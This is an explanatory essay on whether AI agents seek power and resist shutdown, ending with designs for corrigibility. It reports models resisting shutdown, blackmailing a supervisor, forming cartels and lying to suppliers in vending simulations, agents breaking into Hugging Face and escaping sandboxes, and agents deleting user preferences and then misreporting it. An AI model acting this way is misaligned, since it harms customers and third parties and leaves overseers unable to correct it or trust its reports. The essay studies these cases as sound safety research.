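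An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should take the veto, which is certain to prevent that disaster, while the boost would avoid it only about 92 per cent of the time. An agent that cares only about getting one outcome should take the boost, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of success instead of 11 per cent with the veto. Whether most random agents prefer the veto or the boost therefore depends on whether most of them are easy or hard to please, and we can't infer that from our ignorance about their goals.

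Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do no better from any other position, whatever its goal. Real agents are unlikely to have such power, but Tarsney shows that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. The convergence thesis is therefore more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

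Even these agents might not seek power if they already expect to do well without it, just as the company agent has little to gain from resisting a board that rarely wants to switch it off. Tarsney adds that if future agents live among many powerful rivals, as people do now, the thesis may be of little use for predicting their behaviour. Seeking power would be risky and could mean giving up other things they might want, such as a quiet private life.

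An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney thinks this possibility means no one could be certain that an agent would seek power, but it might not change which choice was more likely. If nothing is known about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power seems no more likely than an attraction to it. A developer who had deliberately trained an aversion into an agent would have better information about its preferences.

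One agent can gain power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would each accept anything another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, because one can then get what it wants only if the others cannot stop it. The company agent could therefore become very powerful without weakening the board, as long as it still gave way whenever the directors disagreed with it.

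### From useful to catastrophic

Tarsney also cites the philosopher Nate Sharadin as a sceptic about instrumental convergence arguments in general. Sharadin focuses on what it means to promote a goal. If it means making success more likely, then whether an action promotes a goal depends on what the action is compared with. Disabling an off-switch improves the company agent's chance of success compared with being switched off, but makes no difference compared with being left alone by a board that was never going to use the switch.

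Thorstad argues that even if power does promote most goals, a prediction of catastrophe needs much more. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** for a wide range of goals and situations, certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

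Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Thorstad thinks people don't seek that control partly because they expect to fail, but also because most of them find world domination unappealing.

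The gap between these claims would be smaller for an agent that cared only about profit. Such an agent would weigh the gains from power against the cost and the risk of failure, but not against any scruples. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs a reason to expect agents with very few competing values. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't provide one, because an agent could seek power in their sense in order to help humanity or save the whales.

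### Counting sheep

Thorstad also questions the connection between having more options and avoiding shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available in every other room, so Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal under most versions of the rewards. In the simple example with random values, if nine outcomes involve staying active and 91 involve counting sheep, the agent's favourite will be in Dreamland 91 per cent of the time.

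A defender of the theorem who accepts this result must also accept that designers could make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would see that the sheep states are nearly identical and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it abandons the counting method that made shutdown look unattractive.

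He is right about the counting, but the case that an agent would avoid shutdown can be made without it. The futures open to a working company agent differ by billions of dollars in profit, while it earns nothing in any of the sheep states. Because its goal is profit, the agent has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, however many states are added to either. This argument applies to any agent whose goal depends on things it can influence by staying active, but not to one that has already achieved its goal or that values being off when people want it off.

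### Could its values easily have been different?

Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show how the agent is likely to behave. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would produce a Thorstad who preferred robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder makes three of the four options crimes. A crime would then come out on top in three-quarters of all possible shuffles, but his chance of committing one would not rise to 75 per cent.

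An agent that prefers shutdown to harming people may be in a similar position. Most ways of shuffling its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The shuffled versions matter only if slightly different training could have produced them, and Turner and colleagues' model doesn't represent training. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity for moral learning to reach the right conclusion about disempowering humanity.

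Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial reply, because it covers only goals that fit the training rewards. But its prediction depends on how often training succeeds. Suppose training gives an agent a secure preference for accepting shutdown 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise leaves it with random values and nine alternatives to shutdown. The agent would then avoid shutdown 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent, of the time. If training succeeded only half the time, the figure would be 45 per cent. A 4.5 per cent chance might be tolerable for a system that people can easily replace, but not for one that could realistically gain near-absolute power.

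The theorems cannot establish how often training succeeds. Tarsney explicitly does not claim that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. Gallow concludes that understanding the danger will require careful empirical work on what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

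## What AI agents have done in experiments and in real incidents

Researchers have begun to collect the kind of evidence Gallow asked for. Some have told AI agents to make as much money as possible, much as the board tells its company agent. Others have told agents that someone is about to shut them down. There was also a serious real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

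### A year with a vending machine

The closest match to the company example is *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the start-up Andon Labs in which a language model runs a vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds wholesalers on the internet, haggles with them by email, moves stock and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds.

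Under its instructions, the model's main aim is to earn as much profit and build up as large a bank balance as it can in a year, and only the final balance counts. Like the company's cumulative profit, this objective has a deadline but no upper limit. A lie to a supplier affects it only through the money gained or lost.

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an unofficial summary of one round of tests, quotes a blunter instruction to "do whatever it takes". A model might treat this as permission to break ordinary rules, so misconduct under this instruction is weaker evidence of how a model would behave if told only to make a profit.

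The first agents to try the task showed confusion rather than harmful intent. The original study, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), describes a run of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ended early because the model couldn't work out how to stock the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced by email that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model sent an emergency complaint about unauthorised charges.

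### Cartels and false quotes

By February 2026 the best models could keep a simulated business running for a full year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000 over five runs, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In a version where several agents run machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that the model also lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds.

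The cartel was an instrumental sub-goal, like the company agent's warehouses. Nobody had asked for it, but higher prices raised the final balance. A later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, came closer to seeking power over others. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model's plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The model could then have dictated the competitor's prices.

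In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 4 of 12. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten if both models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. After Andon Labs adjusted for this, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

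In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it later considered the same practice under the name of market stabilisation. This fairly directly supports the reply that an agent can understand a value without being motivated by it. However, the model sometimes justified itself by noting that the customers were simulated, and it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

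### Whether newer models behave better

AI models' behaviour has changed from one release to the next without steadily improving or getting worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the lying or power-seeking seen in earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. Before one price-fixing agreement, it considered whether another agent might report it and decided that no rule forbade the plan. It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent.

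Opus 4.8 was also worse at business, sending roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as the previous version had. When it turned down a dishonest plan, it tended to cite the risk of punishment in its reasoning, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. An agent that refuses because it might be punished has less reason to refuse when it doesn't expect to be caught.

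In July three models from different developers competed in a vending simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At about the same time Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings may be correct, because a year of competing for money puts a model in situations that a developer's own tests may not include.

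Models often misremember prices, so the September results, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), count a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

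| Model | Average final balance, running alone | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods nobody had charged it for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

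The agent that made the most money never lied, so an instruction to maximise profit doesn't have to lead to deception, even in a capable model. The table can't show whether lying increases profit, because the models differ in many ways besides honesty. A better test would be to run the same model many times, with and without a clear rule against lying, and compare its behaviour and profits.

Two results from the autumn also limit what anyone can conclude from these simulations, whose agents are some way from being superhuman profit-maximisers. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test, treated failed suppliers and customer complaints as possible traps, traded timidly and came twelfth. *AutoVend* (2026) simulated a network of machines, and four of the five AI agents did worse than simple stock-control rules.

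### Agents in real businesses

Agents with real customers have mostly failed in less calculated ways. In December 2025 Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* let one Claude agent run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with another agent as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and failed because it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

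A disputed case from November 2026 involves the matchmaking company Keeper. According to its founder, Jake Kozloski, the company told Claude to keep all its members' preferences about looks unless they reduced accuracy. One of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait", and another extended the label to skin tone. A review agent recommended leaving the decision to a person, but the agent correcting the code deleted the skin-tone preferences anyway. Claude later wrote in a draft message that every preference was included. Keeper says about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

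Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejects the charge of sabotage. The evidence comes from Keeper itself. Kozloski had asked a rival company's AI model to check for sabotage by Claude, and that model summarised the logs. If his account is accurate, the agents overrode their instructions and misreported what they had done. But the deletion gained them no money, computing power or protection from shutdown. It looks more like a rule learned in training that one agent misapplied and others copied. An agent can therefore be misaligned without pursuing any of the sub-goals on Bostrom's list.

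### Carrying on after a shutdown notice

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough experiment on shutdown that Thorstad considers in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems, which the models had to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models saw a notice that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

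The models had been told to finish a task, but not that the shutdown mattered more. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 per cent when the instruction explained that it should accept shutdown even if this left the task unfinished. It fell to 2 per cent when the instruction stated that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

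Ambiguous instructions therefore explain most of the behaviour of o3 and GPT-5. They explain Grok 4's behaviour less well, because it kept resisting even after the instructions addressed the conflict directly. The last result suggests that Grok 4 gave the task more weight than the request to stop until someone told it to put the request first.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tried further clarifications on three leading models. Telling the models that they should shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem removed the resistance completely. So did telling them that they were being shut down because they would be wiped and then replaced by a more capable system.

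That last result is compatible with the models having an interest in survival, even though being wiped sounds worse than being paused. An agent that cared only about the mathematics problems would have less reason to resist if a better system was going to take over, just as the company agent had less reason to resist when the board had a good successor ready. A more informative experiment would tell some models that a successor will finish the problems and others that nobody will, and keep everything else the same.

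### A blackmail email

In a study for Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails. Claude 4 could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

This response was more elaborate than ignoring a notice, because the model combined two separate facts into a plan to protect its own operation by manipulating the person with authority over it. But the researchers had written a story that included a deadline, a secret and a person to threaten, and almost anyone reading those emails would guess what was supposed to happen next. The experiment shows that a model could produce blackmail when given the materials for it, but is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would look for such materials in an ordinary office.

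### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) the following month. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

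METR judged that the main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This knowledge is useful to an agent pursuing a high score, just as a survey of the mine was useful to the company agent. The agents harmed Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their objective, though nobody had told them to attack it. Of the cases here, this one best fits the argument's premises about resources and action, and it happened outside a simulation.

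The cause is still uncertain. Developers often train agents on tasks that a program marks automatically, and this could teach an agent to study the marking program wherever it finds one, with little thought about whether doing so helps. The 700 attackers also aren't 700 separate pieces of evidence, because the agents were sharing messages. A few may have come up with the plan and the rest may have followed.

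### Staying within the authorised target

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite ranking in a different test. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that an early version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. That difference, or later training, may explain part of the gap. Even so, the two results make it hard to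 generalise from a score of zero on one test.

Good behaviour in one version of a model evidently doesn't guarantee it in the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions that safety concerns forced OpenAI to abandon its planned rollout of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

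Anthropic's newer models have behaved better on a similar test. The company used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so the improvement didn't come from a loss of skill. It may partly reflect the newest model's greater suspicion that it was being tested, and 3.1 per cent is still more than 50 scenarios.

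### Habit or calculation?

The argument about superhuman systems assumes that agents work out what would help them achieve their goals, but much of the behaviour above could have other causes. A model may have misunderstood its instructions, or played a role that the scenario seemed to suggest. It may have imitated people in its training text, where negotiators often bluff about rival offers. Or it may have repeated behaviour that training rewarded, as Andon Labs believes happened with Claude's misconduct.

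Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one feature of a situation at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result if the explanation is right | Result if the agent reasons about its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | State clearly which instruction comes first | Resistance stops | Resistance continues if the goal still outweighs the instruction |
| Role-play | Remove the drama but keep the incentive | Misconduct fades | Misconduct continues |
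| Imitation of text | Make a familiar trick useless | The agent keeps trying it | The agent drops it |
| Habit from training | Arrange for a successor to finish the task | Resistance continues | Resistance fades |

The false quotes from Opus 5.5 show how the test for imitation would work. The model calculated its invented prices with some care, which looks like reasoning towards a cheaper deal, though it may have picked up the trick from human writing and calculated only the details. Imitation or habit would be the better explanation if it kept inventing quotes for a supplier whose prices it knew were fixed. If it bluffed only when suppliers could lower their prices, it would be responding to the chance of a lower price.

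Even this kind of experiment can mislead, because an agent that cares about both its task and its instructions will stop resisting when the instructions are clear, even though it was reasoning about goals all along. A model's written reasoning helps to explain its behaviour, and Fable 5's remark about controlling the supply chain is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. But the reasoning a model writes before it acts may not have caused the action.

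Cheating harms a supplier equally whether the agent acts from habit or calculation, but the cause affects what the agent is likely to do next. Habits should appear mainly in situations that resemble training, and developers can train them away as they find them. An agent that works out what helps its goal could respond to each correction with a method nobody had thought to forbid. Opus 5.5 gave up the cartels seen in Opus 5 but kept lying to suppliers. Training may have removed one habit, or the agent may have learned that cartels were riskier than lies.

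Clark argues that almost any agent with a settled goal has an incentive to weaken human control, but accepts that nobody yet knows whether today's leading systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. He lists four findings that would count against his argument, and says researchers can currently test for only one of them.

### From present agents to superhuman ones

Thorstad sets out the case for extending these results as an *Empirical Argument* with three steps. First, some leading AI systems now resist shutdown in some situations. Second, some leading future systems will therefore probably do the same without substantial intervention. Third, without such intervention, some will so probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He doesn't expect opponents to dispute the first two steps, but he argues that the third needs far more evidence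 than anyone has.

His objections concern the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, a single study of one task. The models were solving mathematics problems, and carrying on would have done no significant harm. After the instructions were made clearer, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models, which other researchers already considered unusually unsafe. Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the resistance by explaining the request better.

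These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from that experiment. But the objection about a single model is weaker than it looks, because the three most capable models all resisted about nine times in ten before anyone clarified the instructions. If resistance grows with capability, the good behaviour of the weaker models is not very reassuring. The results for Mythos suggest the opposite trend, since escapes became rarer as the models improved. Together, the experiments suggest that training has so far affected conduct at least as much as capability has.

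The attack on Hugging Face also weakens the objection that none of the evidence involves significant harm. But the agents attacked an outside company to learn about a test, and METR's account of their motive doesn't involve avoiding shutdown. Completing Thorstad's third step would require showing that the same agents would resist the people entitled to stop them, with far more at stake.

Another weakness of ordinary tests as evidence about superhuman systems is that they do not show whether an agent holds back because it has good values or because it can tell it would fail. In the ten-year example, the company agent had reason to disable its off-switch only if its chance of success was above 59 per cent. Present agents would usually fail at anything so ambitious, so their restraint could have either explanation. To find out which, researchers would need to test agents that believed they could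 succeed. If the test involved causing a catastrophe, the opportunity would have to be fictional, and the agent would have to be unable to tell that it was.

Experiments with few trials can also miss rare violations. If an agent never exceeds its authority in 300 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 10,000 violations.

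## Can a system be designed to accept correction?

A test can show that an agent let people stop it, but not that it would do so again with more to gain. Some researchers have therefore tried to design agents that have no reason to resist in the first place. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists many kinds of outside correction. They set at least four conditions:

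- The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct or stop it as it changes itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

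A company agent that stopped whenever the board told it to would meet only part of the first condition. It could still mislead the directors so that they never gave the order, ignore a broken shutdown switch, or hand its work to a new program that had no switch.

Designers might add a penalty for each of these tricks. Soares and colleagues object that an agent with a reason to mislead people would then look for ways to influence them that were not covered by the designers' definition of deception. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They want a design in which the agent never has an incentive to mislead people, because a system cleverer than its makers might find a way round any restraint.

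### A reward for shutting down

Soares and colleagues study shutdown as the simplest case of correction. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers decide whether to press a button, and the agent acts again. The agent is rewarded according to its ordinary objective unless the programmers press the button, in which case it is rewarded for shutting down. The size of the shutdown reward is difficult to choose.

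Say the company agent expects 10 units of profit if it keeps running, and there is an even chance that the board presses the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of that profit to reassure the board, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or to alarm it, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. Its expected score depends on the reward:

| Reward for shutdown | Do nothing | Reassure the board | Alarm the board |
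|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

The agent manipulates the board to avoid shutdown when the reward is 4, and to bring shutdown about when the reward is 16. The second case may be worse, because the surest way to make people press the button could be to do something terrible. Only a reward that matches the value of carrying on removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues prove that a reward set too low or too high creates one of them whenever such manipulation is available.

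A reward set in advance to match the agent's expected profit won't stay matched. If the agent wins a contract that doubles that profit, a reward of 10 becomes too small. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulated world, where an agent called the child can switch off an overseer called the mother. The mother's requests interrupt the child's own rewards. In the world used for training, the child does better to switch her off once the reward for serving her falls below about 82 per cent of its own reward. To prevent this, the reward for serving her would have to grow along with everything else the child could gain.

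### Making the agent indifferent

A technique called *utility indifference*, which Soares and colleagues adapt from work by Stuart Armstrong, keeps adjusting the reward to maintain the match. Let U_N be the agent's ordinary objective and U_S its score for shutting down properly. If somebody presses the button after the agent takes action a, the agent receives U_S plus an adjustment:

f(a) = E[U_N, if nobody presses] − E[U_S, if somebody presses]

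E means expected value, given that the agent has taken action a. The first term compensates the agent for what it expected to earn by carrying on. The second cancels what it expected to gain from the shutdown score. The adjustment is already fixed when the agent chooses how to shut down, so it still has a reason to shut down properly. Before then, it expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any profit to make a press more or less likely.

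The agent also won't give up any profit to keep the button working. For example, it might be writing software to run the company's cranes, and making the cranes stop when the board presses the button would cost 0.01 units of profit. Leaving this feature out lowers the agent's expected shutdown score, but the adjustment rises by the same amount. The agent therefore leaves it out to save the 0.01 units, and the cranes keep moving after the agent has shut down.

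The technique also rewards a kind of self-deception. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses its own button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, so the agent's expected score without a press would be 10, and the adjustment would give it 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A company agent might similarly arrange for the board to shut it down after any bad year. If it couldn't reach the button itself, it might do damage so that the board would press it.

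Soares and colleagues suggest that a different method of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second problem, but they think the first is harder to fix. Even deciding what "shut down" means can be difficult. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machinery at once. If it first had to dismantle what it had built, parts of it would have to keep running for days.

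### The off-switch game

An agent might instead have a reason to want people's judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

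Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always knows whether the action is good, they will use the off-switch to stop only a harmful action, so waiting for their decision raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and makes the off-switch useful to the robot.

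Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good gains from waiting, although the gain is small.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. Acting is worth 2, so waiting is better only if e is below 40 per cent. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so e must be below 5 per cent for waiting to be better.

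In general, a robot that gives the action a probability p of being good, where p is above one half, will wait only if e is below 1 − p. The robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts is 1 − p, so the overseer must err less often than the robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch. A superhuman company agent might see its directors similarly. As the agent became more reliable, the directors would have to as well, or it would stop waiting for them.

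This simple rule applies only when the possible gain and loss are equal in size. If a good action gains G and a bad one loses L, waiting beats acting when:

(1 − p) × (1 − e) × L > p × e × G

A robot should defer to a human overseer when the expected harm the overseer would prevent is greater than the expected benefit the overseer would block by mistake. Suppose a robot is 95 per cent sure that an action would gain 10, but would lose 100 if it was wrong. It should defer to any overseer who errs less than about 34 per cent of the time, even though its own error rate is only 5 per cent. So a very capable agent could still have good reason to consult fallible people before doing anything that might be disastrous, but only if it agreed with them about what counts as a disaster.

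The kinds of mistakes people make also matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an overseer who errs mostly when little is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the overseer wrongly blocks an action worth 1 unit about 27 per cent of the time, but an action worth 10 units only about once in 22,000 times. This assumption seems reasonable for choosing a restaurant, but much less so for a plan the overseer can't understand, because higher stakes don't make the right answer any easier to see.

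Designers could make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, so that it waited more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many options. If the robot that was 95 per cent sure believed it was only 60 per cent sure, it would wait for an overseer who was wrong 30 per cent of the time, even though its evidence made waiting worth 6.5 and acting worth 9. The researchers conclude that an agent will be difficult to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

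Later work has tested how far the result extends. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, and even then it may not.

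### When the agent has little reason to listen

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that a small rate of human error can remove a robot's reason to wait for a person's decision. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Rob has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, but its mistake would lose Alice at most 10, while a misleading answer from her could lose her a hotel worth up to 90.

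Alice's answer could be misleading because of a bad phone line, which engineers might fix. But she might also be lying, or deceiving herself about what she wants. An agent that ignored these possibilities would judge people poorly, and so would not be very useful.

Rob has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's opinion if it can still make the decision itself. If Alice had an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would listen to her and then book the hotel whatever she said. Neth's example therefore shows that learning from someone is different from obeying them, although the two lead to the same action when the person is never wrong.

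The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down exactly what people want. Neth argues that designers must instead give the agent suitable starting beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. He uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An agent with strange starting beliefs could be confident that people would accept this, and go ahead without asking.

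Neth also questions whether every agent would value information. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. Some respectable theories of choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent following one of them might refuse free information because it could be misleading. Revising beliefs perfectly also takes an impractical amount of computation in complicated cases, so a realistic agent should allow for mistakes. Neth accepts that such agents might still defer most of the time, but he sees no good reason to think refusals would be extremely rare, and one refusal could do irreversible harm.

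Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also disable its off switch, learn what people want by other means, and then decide what to do. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The designers' mistake is in the formula they gave the agent, and the agent is uncertain only about the formula's details.

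*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that even when an overseer is perfectly rational, an agent can sometimes do best by not deferring to them if each sees only part of the situation. For instance, a director might know that the agent is about to close a plant but not have seen the inspection report that explains why.

### Thornley's theorem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks what kind of agent would shut down when somebody pressed a shutdown button, would not try to prevent or cause the press, and would otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

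In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad sets out the assumptions behind the first theorem. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Thornley assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
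- it prefers a higher chance of something it likes more;
- moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference to it;
- it plans by predicting what it would choose later and working backwards;
- it cares about what results from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. *The Shutdown Problem* adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control the button.

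Making an agent with ordinary preferences indifferent to shutdown would also make it indifferent to how much money it earns. If it is indifferent between shutting down and earning 10, and between shutting down and earning 20, then it must be indifferent between earning 10 and earning 20. It would leave the shutdown button alone, but it would be useless for making money.

Thorstad replies that people's requests can change what an agent prefers. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it. When Thorstad tells him to drop it, the dog does, because once asked he would rather obey. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop.

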